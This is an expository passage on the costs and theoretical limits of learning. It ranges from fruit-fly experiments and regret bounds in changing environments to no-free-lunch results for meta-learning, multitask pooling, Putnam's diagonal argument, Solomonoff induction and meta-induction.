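The trade-off runs in the other direction too. Fly populations bred to age slowly, or to grow on very poor food, learned worse than their controls. But with plenty of food, the better learners survived to adulthood as often as other flies, grew as large and laid as many eggs when young. How much an animal loses by learning better therefore depends on how hard its life is otherwise.

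Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, tested whether using the ability to learn harms flies. They took five lines of good learners and five unselected lines, and switched the quinine between orange and pineapple every day for 24 days. Other flies from the same ten lines were kept the same way but without quinine. From about day 12, the good learners that had to keep relearning laid fewer and fewer eggs compared with their relatives that had nothing to learn. The unselected lines showed no such decline, so the quinine itself did not cause it. About 70% of the flies survived in each cage, whether or not they had to learn.

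Mery and Kawecki offer two possible explanations. Learning may use up energy that would otherwise go into eggs, or memories of earlier days may interfere with newer ones and make it harder for a fly to decide where to lay. The flies' performance on the learning test fits the second explanation fairly well, since it rose until about day 12 and then declined. This pattern did not appear in flies of the same age kept under standard conditions.

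Learning does not always have such large drawbacks. *What are the costs of learning?* describes how selective breeding produced fast learners in a small parasitic wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*, within ten generations. The fast learners' brains were no larger than those of other wasps, and the trade-offs were modest. None of these experiments measures the drawbacks in units of successful choices, as the rule requires, so they support the rule's direction better than its exact threshold.

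### How much of the past to remember

Statisticians face a similar problem when the quantity they are estimating drifts. More data normally improves an estimate, but here the extra data is older and may be misleading.

Suppose the normal temperature for the date rises by 0.1 degrees a day in spring, and each day's temperature typically differs from normal by 2 degrees, independently of other days. Someone estimates tomorrow's normal temperature by averaging the last *w* days. Random variation contributes an error of about 2/√*w* degrees, which shrinks as *w* grows. But those days are on average (*w* + 1)/2 days before tomorrow, so the estimate is also too low by 0.1 × (*w* + 1)/2 degrees, which grows with *w*. The typical total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two errors.

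| Days averaged | Error from random variation | Error from old data | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 1.17 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 1.55 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 5.05 | 5.05 |

Averaging the last nine days of readings works best. Averaging the last hundred does much worse than using only today's reading, even though all hundred are accurate. In general, if the random variation is σ and the drift per day is δ, the best number of days to average is roughly the cube root of 2σ²/δ². That number falls to about a quarter if the drift becomes eight times as fast, and it rises if the readings are noisier.

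(The forecaster could do better by fitting a rising line to the readings, because steady warming is itself a regularity. A short memory is the remedy for drift that nobody can predict.)

Animals may adjust their memories in a similar way. Dunlap-Lehtilä modelled what an animal should remember when the world changes at different rates, and found in an experiment with blue jays that the effect of the rate of change depended on how much time had passed.

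### Regret when the environment keeps changing

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, worked out what a learner can achieve when it knows a limit on the total amount of change but nothing about the pattern. In their setting, the learner chooses a number or a set of numbers in each round, such as a price, and incurs a loss that depends on the choice. The loss function is unknown and may change from round to round. They measure each change by the largest difference it makes to the loss from any choice, and add these up over all *T* rounds. They call the limit on this total, *V*, the *variation budget*. It allows a few large jumps, many small steps, or any other pattern with a total of no more than *V*.

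They calculate regret against a demanding standard, a rival who knows every cost function in advance and makes the best choice in each round. In one of their examples, the cost of choosing *x* is *x*² in the first half of the rounds and *x*² − 2*x* in the second half. The rival chooses 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. The best single choice for all rounds is ½, and its total cost is *T*/4 higher than the rival's.

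Their method for coping with change is crude. The learner uses a standard algorithm designed to compete with the best single choice, but every *m* rounds it starts again and discards nearly everything it has learned. Its regret is then at most

(number of restarts) × (the algorithm's regret over *m* rounds) + 2*mV*.

The first term is the regret from forgetting. For a typical algorithm, regret over *m* rounds grows like √*m*, so this term is about *T*/√*m*, leaving out constants, and it falls as the batches get longer. The second term is the regret from relying on old data, and it rises with batch length because the costs have more time to change. The sum is smallest when *m* is about (*T*/4*V*) to the power of 2/3.

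Over a million rounds with a budget of 2, the learner should restart every 2,500 rounds, for a total regret of about 30,000, or 0.03 per round. If the budget is 250, which allows 125 times as much change, the learner should restart 25 times as often, every 100 rounds, and its regret is five times larger, at 0.15 per round.

Besbes and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the rates in the last column of this table, apart from constant factors. The cost function is *convex* if its curve has a single valley, and *strongly convex* if the curve also bends upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount.

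| Cost function | What the learner observes | Regret without change | Regret with a budget of *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Slope, with noise | √*T* | ∛(*VT*²) |
| Strongly convex | Slope, with noise | log *T* | √(*VT*) |
| Strongly convex | Cost, with noise | √*T* | ∛(*VT*²) |

Even a small amount of change greatly increases the regret. In the second row, a budget of 1 for the whole million rounds raises it from about 14 to about 1,000, leaving out constants.

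In every row, though, the average regret per round goes to zero as long as the budget grows more slowly than *T*, so the environment never has to stop changing. If the change in round *t* is about 1/√*t*, for example, the total grows like √*T*. A learner's average performance can then get arbitrarily close to the all-knowing rival's, but slowly. In the first row, halving the average regret takes 64 times as many rounds.

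If change doesn't slow down, the budget is proportional to *T*, and so is the regret. Suppose the learner can switch freely between the two doors from the previous section, and every ten rounds a coin toss decides which door gives the reward of 1. Earlier blocks don't help with the first round of a new one, so every learner gets that round wrong half the time. A good learner then knows which door to use for the other nine. Its regret averages half a point per block, or 50 over a thousand rounds and 50,000 over a million.

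Now suppose that each block is twice as long as the one before, with lengths of 10, 20, 40 and so on. A million rounds then contain only 17 blocks, and the expected regret is 8.5. Besbes and colleagues use the same idea, with noisy observations, to prove their lower bound in the first row. At the start of each batch, they randomly choose one of two cost functions so similar that the learner can't quickly tell which it is facing.

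Learning can be worthwhile even when regret grows in proportion to time, because this regret compares the learner with a rival who knows the future, whereas Stephens's rule compares it with a fixed habit. With a coin toss every ten rounds, the learner picks the right door 95% of the time, while any fixed choice is right half the time. Learning is therefore worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than 45 points, even though the learner's mistakes never become less frequent.

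## Can experience teach a learner which regularities to expect?

An insect that returns to yesterday's plant does well only if the nectar tends to stay put. If the nectar switched between two plants every night, the insect would do better to try the other plant each day. A learner therefore needs some expectation about which regularities hold, and earlier experience is a natural source. People trust smooth curves because smooth curves have fitted past problems, and evolution may have built similar expectations into animals. Ebtekar and colleagues think evolution is a promising test of this idea, since it seems implausible that microbes billions of years ago "knew" much. If their descendants can learn, perhaps such expectations can come from experience alone.

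*Meta-learning* means using experience of earlier problems to choose how to learn on later ones. It often works very well, but the no-free-lunch argument applies to it too.

### Counting whole problems

Suppose a traveller visits a hundred towns. Every town serves the same eight kinds of oatmeal bowl but has its own tastes, so there are 256 possible functions for each town. The traveller tries all eight kinds before moving on. In the first 99 towns, taste depended only on temperature. Will taste also depend only on temperature in the hundredth?

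Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the record gives no guidance if every sequence of towns counts equally. The trick is to treat each whole problem as a single data point:

1. Number the 256 functions from 0 to 255.
2. The journey is now one function, which assigns one of 256 outputs to each of a hundred inputs (the towns).
3. The traveller has seen this function's value at 99 inputs. By the count for ordinary functions, the journeys that fit the record split evenly among the possible outputs at the remaining input.

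So 256 journeys fit, one for each function the last town could have. Taste depends on temperature alone in four of them, so the chance of this is 1 in 64, the same as before the first town. In general, suppose there are *N* problems, each with *n* inputs and *k* outputs, and a learner has seen the first *m* in full. Then *k*⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁾ⁿ sequences of problems fit what it has seen, and each of the *k*ⁿ possible functions comes next in exactly *k*⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁻¹⁾ⁿ of them.

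Tasting a few bowls in the new town doesn't help either. We can list every bowl in every town as a separate case, 800 in all, and apply the original count to the list. After 99 complete towns and seven bowls in the hundredth, the eighth bowl is still tasty in exactly half of the journeys that fit. (Schmidhuber's argument about program length gave a similar result for almost all problems, but this count is exact and doesn't need a universal computer.)

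Equal weights are as strong an assumption here as they were for single environments, because they amount to assuming that the towns are unrelated. Nobody who had seen 99 such towns would believe that, but they would probably justify their doubt by saying that neighbouring towns usually have similar tastes, which is more experience of the same kind. This is Hume's circle again, with whole problems in place of loaves of bread. The corollary shows that a record of past problems supports an expectation about the next one only if we add an assumption that links them. It gives no reason to expect a surprise in the hundredth town.

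### A population that contains every function

The same limit applies to natural selection in a toy model by Ebtekar and colleagues. Each creature in an infinite population computes a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. Every day, all the creatures receive the same number, and only those that output that number survive. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. The function that always survives is *f*(*x*) = *x*. The model doesn't need mutation because an infinite population can contain every function from the start.

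If the first creatures are a uniform sample of all functions, one in 19 survives each day. After three days, one in 6,859 of the original population is left. These survivors all look well adapted, and they would pass any of the three old tests again. But when a new number comes up on day four, only one in 19 of them survives, as on day one. The calculation is the same as updating a uniform prior on the data, with the first creatures as the prior and the survivors as the updated beliefs.

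A uniform population includes creatures that compute *f*(*x*) = *x*, but they start out as about one in 2 × 10²⁴. Their share grows 19-fold with each new number tested, yet after tests on eighteen of the nineteen numbers they are still only one in 19 of the survivors.

A slight bias at the start makes a large difference. Suppose a small share of the first creatures compute straight-line rules, with all 361 lines equally common, and the rest are a uniform sample as before. The first two tests shrink both groups by the same proportion. After that, the surviving line creatures pass every test, while only one in 19 of the others passes each test. The table shows how many creatures survive each day's test if every test uses a new number.

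| Extra straight-line creatures at the start | Day 4 | Day 6 | Day 8 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| One in a million | 5.3% | 5.9% | 73% | 99.9% |
| One in a hundred | 21% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Selection can therefore turn a slight bias into a very strong one within days, but only if the bias already exists. The bias also has to suit the environment. If creatures survived by computing the odd-looking cubic that agrees with *f*(*x*) = *x* only at 4, 8 and 11, the remaining line creatures would all die on day four, and the rest would go on surviving at the chance rate.

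Ebtekar and colleagues don't think that real evolution started from a uniform population. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that a simple circuit can compute were probably more common than others from the beginning. The fruit flies that evolved better learning in the laboratory started with far more than this bias toward simple functions, since they could already tell orange from pineapple.

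### Choosing the method with the worst record

A learner might try to avoid choosing a bias by testing several methods and keeping the one that has predicted best, as cross-validation does within a single data set. Wolpert argues that science also depends on assuming that the theory that best predicted one set of new experiments will best predict later ones. But anti-cross-validation, which keeps the method with the worst record, did better than cross-validation in the earlier example where exactly four of the eight bowls were tasty.

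Suppose the learner has now tried all four hot bowls and all were tasty. As in that example, cross-validation chooses the *majority* rule, which predicts the more common outcome for the four cold bowls, and anti-cross-validation chooses the *anti-majority* rule, which predicts the opposite.

| Environments, equally likely | Cross-validation's error on cold bowls | Anti-cross-validation's error on cold bowls |
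|---|---|---|
| All eight bowls tasty, or none | 0% | 100% |
| Only the hot bowls tasty, or only the cold ones | 100% | 0% |
| All 256 | 50% | 50% |

The four tastings are the same in every row, so the learner can't tell from them which row it is in. In the second row, the hot bowls completely determine the cold ones, but a learner that trusts good records draws exactly the wrong conclusion from the hot bowls.

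The errors in the first two rows add up to 100% in every environment. Wolpert points out that the two rules always make opposite predictions about a new bowl and the two methods always choose opposite rules, so exactly one method is right about each new bowl. The no-free-lunch theorems already implied that anti-cross-validation beats guessing under some prior and that cross-validation does worse than guessing under some prior. For this pair of rules, these are the same priors. Wolpert concludes that, in this sense, no such method is guaranteed to succeed whenever any method can, but grants that other ways of comparing methods may favour one of them.

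In practice, methods that rely on past performance do very well. Wolpert mentions *stacking*, which combines the predictions of several methods and outperformed 203 other algorithms at predicting links in networks. But anyone who takes this as a reason to trust such methods on the next problem is applying cross-validation again, this time to the methods themselves. Somebody who applied anti-cross-validation to the same history would choose it for the next problem because it had failed nearly every time. Applying either method to the record leads to choosing that same method, so the record can't show which one to use.

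### What related problems make possible

If we assume that problems are related, earlier ones can help a lot with later ones. Suppose a learner working with the numbers 0 to 18 knows that every problem it meets is a cubic, *ax*³ + *bx*² + *cx* + *d*, with the same *a* and *b* each time. It doesn't know the values of *a* and *b*. The first problem takes four observations, which reveal all four coefficients. Every later problem takes only two, because only *c* and *d* are new. A hundred problems then take 202 observations instead of 400.

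*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) develops a general theory of this kind of saving. In the model, a fixed source produces tasks at random. For handwriting, one task might be to tell the letter A from all other characters, and another to do the same for B. The learner starts with a family of function classes instead of a single class. It receives *n* tasks with *m* examples of each, and looks for the class whose best functions fit those tasks best on average. For a new task from the same source, it searches only that class.

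Baxter proved that if the family is not too rich, and both *n* and *m* are large enough, a class that contains good solutions to the training tasks will very probably contain good solutions to most new tasks. It may still lack good solutions to some, because a low average error across tasks can include high errors on a few. If the best functions in the class have an average error of 5%, the error could be 50% on as many as one task in ten.

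The main application is to neural networks that share a set of *features*, quantities that the network computes from the raw input. Suppose there are *k* features, and computing them involves *W* adjustable numbers that are the same for every task. Each task also has about *k* numbers of its own, which determine how it uses the features. The number of examples needed per task then grows like

*k* + *W*/*n*.

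In the example with cubics, *k* and *W* are both 2. The next table uses 10 features and 10,000 shared numbers and leaves out constants.

| Tasks learned together | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,010 | 10,010 |
| 100 | 110 | 11,000 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 110,000 |
| A new task, once the features are known | 10 | 10 |

A hundred tasks together take only about 10% more examples than a single task, because nearly all the data go into learning the features, which the learner has to do only once. If there are no shared features to learn, *W* is zero and extra tasks don't help. Baxter also proved that, for a type of network with yes-or-no features, no method can do much better than this formula.

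To guarantee that the features will suit new tasks, the theory requires a number of training tasks proportional to *W*, or about 10,000 in this example. This seems far too pessimistic. In an experiment that Baxter and Peter Bartlett reported in 1998, a network used 400 Japanese characters to learn features that contained several hundred thousand adjustable numbers. The same features were good enough to classify about 2,600 characters it had not seen.

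All of these savings depend on two assumptions. One is that later tasks come from the same source as earlier ones. If a new cubic has different values of *a* and *b*, a learner that relies on the old values will fit its two observations perfectly and be wrong on at least sixteen of the nineteen inputs. The learner can't detect the error from those observations, because any two observations fit some rule in its chosen class.

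The other assumption is that the family includes a suitable class. Baxter calls the choice of family the learner's *hyper-bias*. If the family consists of one perfect class, the learner has nothing left to learn about bias. If its only class contains every function, the learner can't narrow its search however many tasks it sees. In a Bayesian version of the model, which Baxter published in 1996 as *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, the equivalent assumption is that the true prior is among the candidates the learner starts with. The learner can then discover that prior by sampling tasks.

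### Pooling data from several sources

A hospital that wants to learn from other hospitals' records may not know which hospitals have patients like its own. It could pool all the records or look for a method for choosing records based on the data.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, showed that such a method can't always succeed, even in a case that looks very favourable. In their setting, the same rule is best for every data set, and the sources differ only in how noisy the answers are and which cases come up often. When there are enough data sets and each is small, no method that sees only the data can guarantee doing substantially better than it could with the target's own examples alone. If the method also receives a ranking of the sources by how closely they relate to the target, it can make its error as small as we like, given enough data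 sets.

A simplified example shows how the useful information gets lost. A million data sets each contain ten answers to the same yes-or-no question. One set comes from a source that is always right, and the answers in all the others are coin tosses. About 977 of the coin-toss sets will contain ten yeses, and about 977 will contain ten noes. The reliable set adds one to one of these groups, but chance alone typically makes their sizes differ by about 44. The best guess from the data alone is right about 51% of the time, and the majority of all ten million answers is right about 50.1% of the time. A person who knows which source is reliable only has to read one of its answers.

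Hanneke and Kpotufe proved, however, that pooling is close to the best possible approach when noise is low, meaning that in every source the right answer is more common than the wrong one by at least some fixed margin. If the coins in the example were right 60% of the time, ten million pooled answers would be enough to identify the right answer. Pooling also works if a fixed share of the data comes from sources close to the target. But it can do harm even when the same rule is best for every source. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe two such data sets, one much larger than the other. The smaller set alone is enough to predict new cases like its own well, but adding the larger set raises the expected error rate to at least 25 percentage points above the best rule's. Pooling the same two sets works fine for predicting cases like those in the larger one.

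A ranking helps so much because the learner only has to decide how far down the list to go. Without one, there are more than 10³⁰ ways to choose which of a hundred data sets to use. In a drifting environment, for example, ranking the data from newest to oldest may be enough. Even a rough ranking is useful, but it has to come from knowledge about the sources.

Larger data sets might reveal which sources are reliable. In the example, forty answers from each source would be enough, because almost certainly none of a million coins would give forty identical answers. Hanneke and Kpotufe's theorem covers only data sets with fewer than 2/β − 1 examples each, where β measures how mild the noise is, from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (low noise). At β = 1/2, the limit is two examples per data set.

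Hanneke and Xu (2026) removed this restriction in *When More Data Doesn't Help*. They proved that however large each data set is, a method that sees only the data can do much worse than one that knows which sources are good, if there are enough data sets. In the example, with a quadrillion sources giving forty answers each, the reliable one would again be hidden among about 1,800 lucky coins.

The proof requires far more data sets than anyone is likely to have. With β = 1/2 and ten examples in each set, it uses at least ten billion sets, and Hanneke and Xu leave open whether a learner could succeed with fewer. In their construction, pooling does nearly as well as any method can from the data alone, and its error still falls as more sets arrive, though more slowly than it could. The theorems therefore rule out a universal guarantee, but they are weak evidence that combining a few dozen hospitals'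 records will fail.

### The regress of biases

If a learner can learn its bias from related tasks, perhaps it can learn its hyper-bias too. Baxter raised this possibility and pointed to work by John Langford that extends the model to any number of levels. For example, a learner of cubics might not know which of the four coefficients stay the same from one problem to the next. After several series of problems, each with its own fixed values, it could work out which coefficients typically stay fixed within a series and use that knowledge from the start of the next one.

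But every added level needs its own list of candidates and its own assumption that future cases come from the same source as past ones. The counting argument also applies at every level. Just as we numbered the functions and treated a whole town as one data point, we can number the possible journeys and treat a whole journey as one data point. If all sequences of journeys count equally, a hundred past journeys don't help to predict the next one. The argument also applies to systems that rewrite their own learning rules, since their record of which changes helped is more data.

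Baxter considers the objection that a hyper-bias may be as hard to choose as a bias, and replies that it is often much easier. A designer has to know a lot about handwriting to choose good features for reading it, but to let a network learn the features, the designer only has to assume that a useful set of shared features exists and that the network is large enough to express it. The toy model of evolution supports this reply, because reducing the starting share of line creatures from one in a hundred to one in a million makes the bias ten thousand times weaker but delays adaptation by only about three days.

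Experience can build most of a learner's bias, as long as the problems are related and the learner starts with some suitable preference, however slight. More experience can't supply that first preference, because without it the learner must weigh every continuation of the record equally. It has to come from outside the data, whether from a designer, the chemistry in which life began, or whatever methods the learner happens to have available. A preference from any of these sources can work even if nobody can justify it. For example, the insect that returns to yesterday's plant finds nectar if the nectar stays in the same place, whether or not the insect had reason to expect that.

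## Is there one general learner that no other can much outperform?

Every learner needs some preference that does not come from its data. Perhaps one preference is broad enough that a learner using it everywhere would never do much worse than a learner with a different one. No computer program can succeed wherever at least one other learner does. Never doing much worse than other learners is an easier standard, but a learner can meet it and still predict badly if the others predict badly too.

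### A record that defeats a given program

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the basic argument in 1963, as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. Suppose a learner is a computer program that reads a record of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for the next entry. We can use the program itself to construct a record that it never learns to predict:

1. Run the program on the record so far, which is empty at first.
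2. If the program gives 1 a probability above one half, make the next entry 0. Otherwise, make it 1.
3. Return to step 1 with the longer record.

The program gives every entry of this record a probability of at most one half, however long the record becomes. But the record follows a fixed rule, because the three steps that generate it are themselves a program. Another program can therefore run those steps and predict every entry with certainty.

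We can try this on Laplace's rule, which gives 1 a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* ones in *n* entries. This probability starts at 1/2, so the first entry is 1. It rises to 2/3, so the second is 0. It falls to 2/4, so the third is 1, then rises to 3/5, so the fourth is 0. The record alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Most people would notice the pattern within ten entries, but Laplace's rule never predicts it, because its probabilities depend only on how many 1s and 0s have appeared, not on their order.

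Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes this as a conflict between two reasonable demands. A general learner should eventually learn every pattern that a program can generate, and it should itself be a program. Putnam's argument shows that no learner meets both.

An obvious repair is to add the missing pattern to the program. Belot proves that this kind of repair always works for learners that make definite guesses and count as successful if they are right from some point on. For any such learner and any list of sequences that a single program can generate, a new learner can master everything the old one did, plus everything on the list. The new learner counts its own mistakes and copies the old learner while the count is even. While the count is odd, it follows the first sequence on the list that fits the record so far, or copies the old learner if none fits.

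Suppose the old learner always predicts 1, and the list contains only the street lamp's record, 1 0 0 1 0 0 .... On that record, the new learner gets the second entry wrong, switches to the list, and is right from then on. If the record is instead 1 0 followed by endless 1s, it again gets the second entry wrong and switches to the list, then gets the third wrong, switches back, and is right from then on. Because the new learner switches modes after every mistake, it could make infinitely many mistakes only by making infinitely many in each mode. It therefore eventually stops making mistakes on any sequence that one of the modes eventually gets right.

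A similar construction works under the relaxed standard, where mistakes only have to become rare. In this case, the new learner introduces the listed sequences so slowly that they cause at most 20 additional mistakes in the first million entries.

We can then do the same to the improved learner, and so on without end. Putnam concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

Belot also describes a rival that is not better but opposite. A learner's "evil twin" reverses all its predictions. If the learner is right from some point on, its twin is wrong from that point on, so they never succeed on the same sequence. Any program has a twin that is also a program, and whoever chooses between them gives up every sequence that the other would have learned. (This is a separate problem from the rarity of a learner's successes, which Belot measured by their size as a collection.)

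### Settling for low regret

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach hoped to justify induction without proving that it works. He hoped to show that induction succeeds if any method does, so that we lose nothing by using it. His rule was to expect the frequency observed so far to continue. If the frequency settles to a fixed value in the long run, the rule's estimates will approach that value. In the record 1 0 1 0 1 0, the rule correctly gives a frequency of one half, but this doesn't help predict the next entry. A simpler method that expects the digits to alternate would predict every entry correctly for as long as the pattern continued.

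Part of the idea holds if we fix a list of rivals in advance and ask only for low regret against each of them. Suppose every forecaster states a probability for the next entry and loses log₂(1/*p*) bits if it gave the actual outcome a probability of *p*. It loses 1 bit if *p* was 50%, 2 bits if *p* was 25%, and nothing if *p* was 100%. The probabilities it gives to successive entries multiply, so their logarithms add, and its total loss is log₂(1/*P*), where *P* is the probability it gave to the whole record.

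Now give each rival a positive weight, with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and predict with the weighted mixture. The mixture's probability for a record is the weighted sum of the rivals' probabilities. It can't be smaller than any single term in that sum, so for every rival *i*

*P*(mixture) ≥ *w*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ.

Taking logarithms and reversing the sign gives

loss of mixture − loss of rival *i* ≤ log₂(1/*w*ᵢ).

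The regret against a rival is therefore at most minus the logarithm of that rival's weight. With ten equally weighted rivals, this bound is 3.3 bits, and with a million it is 20 bits. The bound holds for all records of any length, even if an opponent who knows the mixture chooses the entries to maximize its regret.

For the bag with two bent coins, giving each coin a weight of one half limits the regret to 1 bit. If the first two tosses are heads, the mixture has given them probabilities of 50% and 82%, while a forecaster who knew it was the heads-heavy coin would have said 90% both times. The mixture has then lost 0.98 bits more than that forecaster, so if heads keep coming, its regret can grow by only about 0.02 bits.

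In principle, the list can contain every forecasting program. There are infinitely many, but we can put them in order and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The mixture would then have limited regret against every computable forecaster on every record, and it would learn every computable sequence.

By Putnam's argument, no program can compute the mixture. If a program could list exactly the forecasters that always answer, it could compute the mixture, and we could then construct a computable record that the mixture predicts badly. But no program can make this list, because some programs answer for a while and then run forever without answering again, and no general procedure can identify all of these.

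### Solomonoff induction

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a more specific mixture in 1964, and Leonid Levin gave it a rigorous form in the early 1970s. In this mixture, a universal computer runs an endless string of coin tosses as its program. The prior probability of a given record is the probability that the computer's output begins with that record. A random string begins with a particular 20-bit program about one time in a million and a particular 30-bit program about one time in a billion, so shorter programs get more weight. *Solomonoff induction* predicts the next entry by comparing the prior probabilities of the two ways the record could continue.

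If a 100-bit program prints the street lamp's record, its weight is at least 1/2¹⁰⁰, so Solomonoff induction loses at most 100 bits on that record, however long the lamp runs. Each time it guesses wrong, it has given the right entry a probability of one half or less and loses at least 1 bit, so it makes at most 100 wrong guesses.

Solomonoff's list includes the programs that stop printing. This makes the list easy to draw up, since we can list all programs, but the probabilities that the next digit is 0 and that it is 1 may add up to less than 1. It also lets us approximate the prior probability of a record from below. We run more and more programs for longer and longer, and keep a total, which never falls, of the weights of those whose output begins with the record.

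Predictions are harder to approximate because the probability that the next entry is 1 is a ratio of two of these totals. Both keep rising at unknown rates, so the ratio can move in either direction, and nobody can tell how far it is from its final value.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that we can't approximate every prediction of Solomonoff induction from below. If we could, we could write 1s until the approximation showed that another 1 had a probability above one half. This would happen eventually, because Solomonoff induction learns the sequence that continues with 1s forever. We would then write a 0 and start again. The resulting sequence is computable, so Solomonoff induction should learn it, but each of its infinitely many 0s comes just when Solomonoff induction gives another 1 a probability above one half.

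Anyone using Solomonoff induction would have to stop the approximation at some point and use the current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is itself a program, so Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg adds that allowing learners from any higher level of the standard hierarchy of incomputable functions doesn't help, because one of the two arguments applies at every level.

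Solomonoff's prior is far from uniform, so the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, proved that under this prior some algorithm averages an error below 1/2 on unseen cases. Their result covers yes-or-no problems with 2ⁿ possible inputs, when the learner has seen all but a fixed number of them and *n* is large enough.

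For example, suppose there are about a million kinds of oatmeal bowl, someone has tried all but two, and every one was tasty. Four functions fit these results. Under equal weights, each has a probability of 1/4. Solomonoff's prior favors "all tasty", which has a short description that hardly changes as the number of kinds grows. The description of a function with one exception has to specify which of the million kinds it is, which usually takes about 20 more bits, so that function has roughly a millionth of the weight. The learner should therefore predict that the last two kinds are tasty. For all other training data, the proof uses whichever of "always tasty" and "never tasty" is better on average, which can't have an average error above 1/2.

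The theorem guarantees an advantage over guessing only because of the records in which all the answers were the same, and the advantage may be tiny. Lattimore and Hutter call it "extremely weak", and they doubt that even the best algorithm would do well without good training data. They also point out that the limit on Solomonoff induction's mistakes doesn't indicate when it will make them. This matters for a learner that trains first and gets no feedback afterwards. If there are 100 test cases, a learner with a limit of 100 mistakes could still get every case wrong.

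### Weighting forecasters by their past success

A learner could instead compete with a short list of methods that people can actually run. Gerhard Schurz bases a proposed solution to Hume's problem on this idea. He calls it *meta-induction* because it applies induction to the success of prediction methods.

In one version, *K* forecasters each name a number between 0 and 1 in every round, and each forecaster's loss is the distance between that number and the outcome. The learner predicts a weighted average of their numbers.

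1. Every forecaster starts with a weight of 1. When a forecaster loses *l* points in a round, multiply its weight by *e*^(−η*l*), where η determines how quickly unsuccessful forecasters lose influence.
2. If the learner itself loses *l* points in a round, the total weight shrinks to at most *e*^(−η*l* + η²/8) times what it was. (This follows from a standard inequality about averages.)
3. After *T* rounds, the total weight is therefore at most *K* × *e*^(−η*L* + η²*T*/8), where *L* is the learner's total loss. But it is at least the weight of the best forecaster, *e*^(−η*B*), where *B* is that forecaster's total loss.
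4. Comparing the two gives *L* − *B* ≤ (ln *K*)/η + η*T*/8. The limit is lowest when both terms are equal, and the regret is then at most √(*T* × ln *K* / 2).

With 10 forecasters and 1,000 rounds, η should be about 0.136. Each term is then about 17, so the total regret is at most 34 points, or 0.034 per round. The table shows the limit on average regret for other cases.

| Forecasters | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
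|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.034 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.186 | 0.059 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.263 | 0.083 | 0.026 |

Multiplying the number of forecasters by 100,000 less than triples the limit, and the limit goes to zero as the rounds continue. As with the mixture, this requires no assumption about the environment.

It is important to average the forecasters rather than copy the leader. Suppose one forecaster always says 1, the other always says 0, and each outcome is the opposite of what the current leader says. A learner that copies the leader is wrong every time, although one of the two forecasters is right at least half the time. (Wolpert explains these results with a simplified rule that copies the leader and describes it as superior whatever happens, which this example contradicts.)

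Schurz's argument has two steps. First, weighting accessible methods by their success is reasonable in any environment, because of the limit on regret. Second, methods that expect observed patterns to continue have so far done better than their rivals, so we have a reason to prefer them. Schurz thinks the argument isn't circular, because the first step doesn't assume that the future resembles the past.

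The first step is sound, but the limit on regret isn't enough to justify the second. Suppose one forecaster is right for 1,000 rounds and then wrong for the next 1,000, while another does the reverse. Each loses 1,000 points in total. Weighting by success favours the first forecaster through almost all of the second thousand rounds, and loses about 987 points in them. Its total loss is still about 1,000, well within the limit. A method can therefore have low regret over the whole run and still lose almost every available point in the second half, so the theorem doesn't show that the forecaster with the better record at round 1,000 will do better from then on.

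Wolpert objects instead that, averaged uniformly over all records, meta-induction loses half a point per round, the same as every other method. This is consistent with the limit on regret because the two results compare methods in different ways. The next table uses the forecasters "always 1" and "always 0" over 1,000 rounds, where the regret is at most 19 points.

| Record | Loss of "always 1" | Loss of the weighted average |
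|---|---|---|
| All 1s | 0 | At most 19 |
| Half 1s, half 0s | 500 | At most 519 |
| All 0s | 1,000 | At most 19 |

The weighted average can lose to "always 1" by at most 19 points, but it can win by 981 or more. Yet both methods lose exactly 500 points on average over all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ records, because records with a large surplus of 0s are extremely rare. Such an advantage, which Wolpert calls "head-to-head", depends on comparing two methods record by record, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems compare each method's average performance. The contrast is sharper for endless records, because equal weights give a total probability of zero to all the records in which the weighted average does better than "always 1" in the long run.

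Wolpert argues that, under most conventional versions of Bayesian decision theory, a head-to-head advantage is no reason to prefer a method. That seems right for people who have a prior, since they can work out which method has the lowest expected loss and use it. The limit on regret is still useful to people who have no prior they trust. If they relied on one of the ten forecasters, they could lose hundreds of points more than they would have with another. A method with the regret limit loses at most 34 points more than the best forecaster over 1,000 rounds.

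The guarantee doesn't make any of the forecasters good. If all ten do no better than a coin toss, neither does their weighted average. Wolpert also doubts that the result justifies much of what scientists do, since they consider only a few theories at a time and don't revise them after every observation.

### The choice of computer

Solomonoff's list includes every program, but a program's weight depends on its length, which depends on the computer. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the only limit on the effect of changing the computer is the length of a program that translates between the old computer and the new one. If that length is 1,000 bits, the limit is useless for a record of 1,000 entries, since predicting "50%" every time loses only 1,000 bits.

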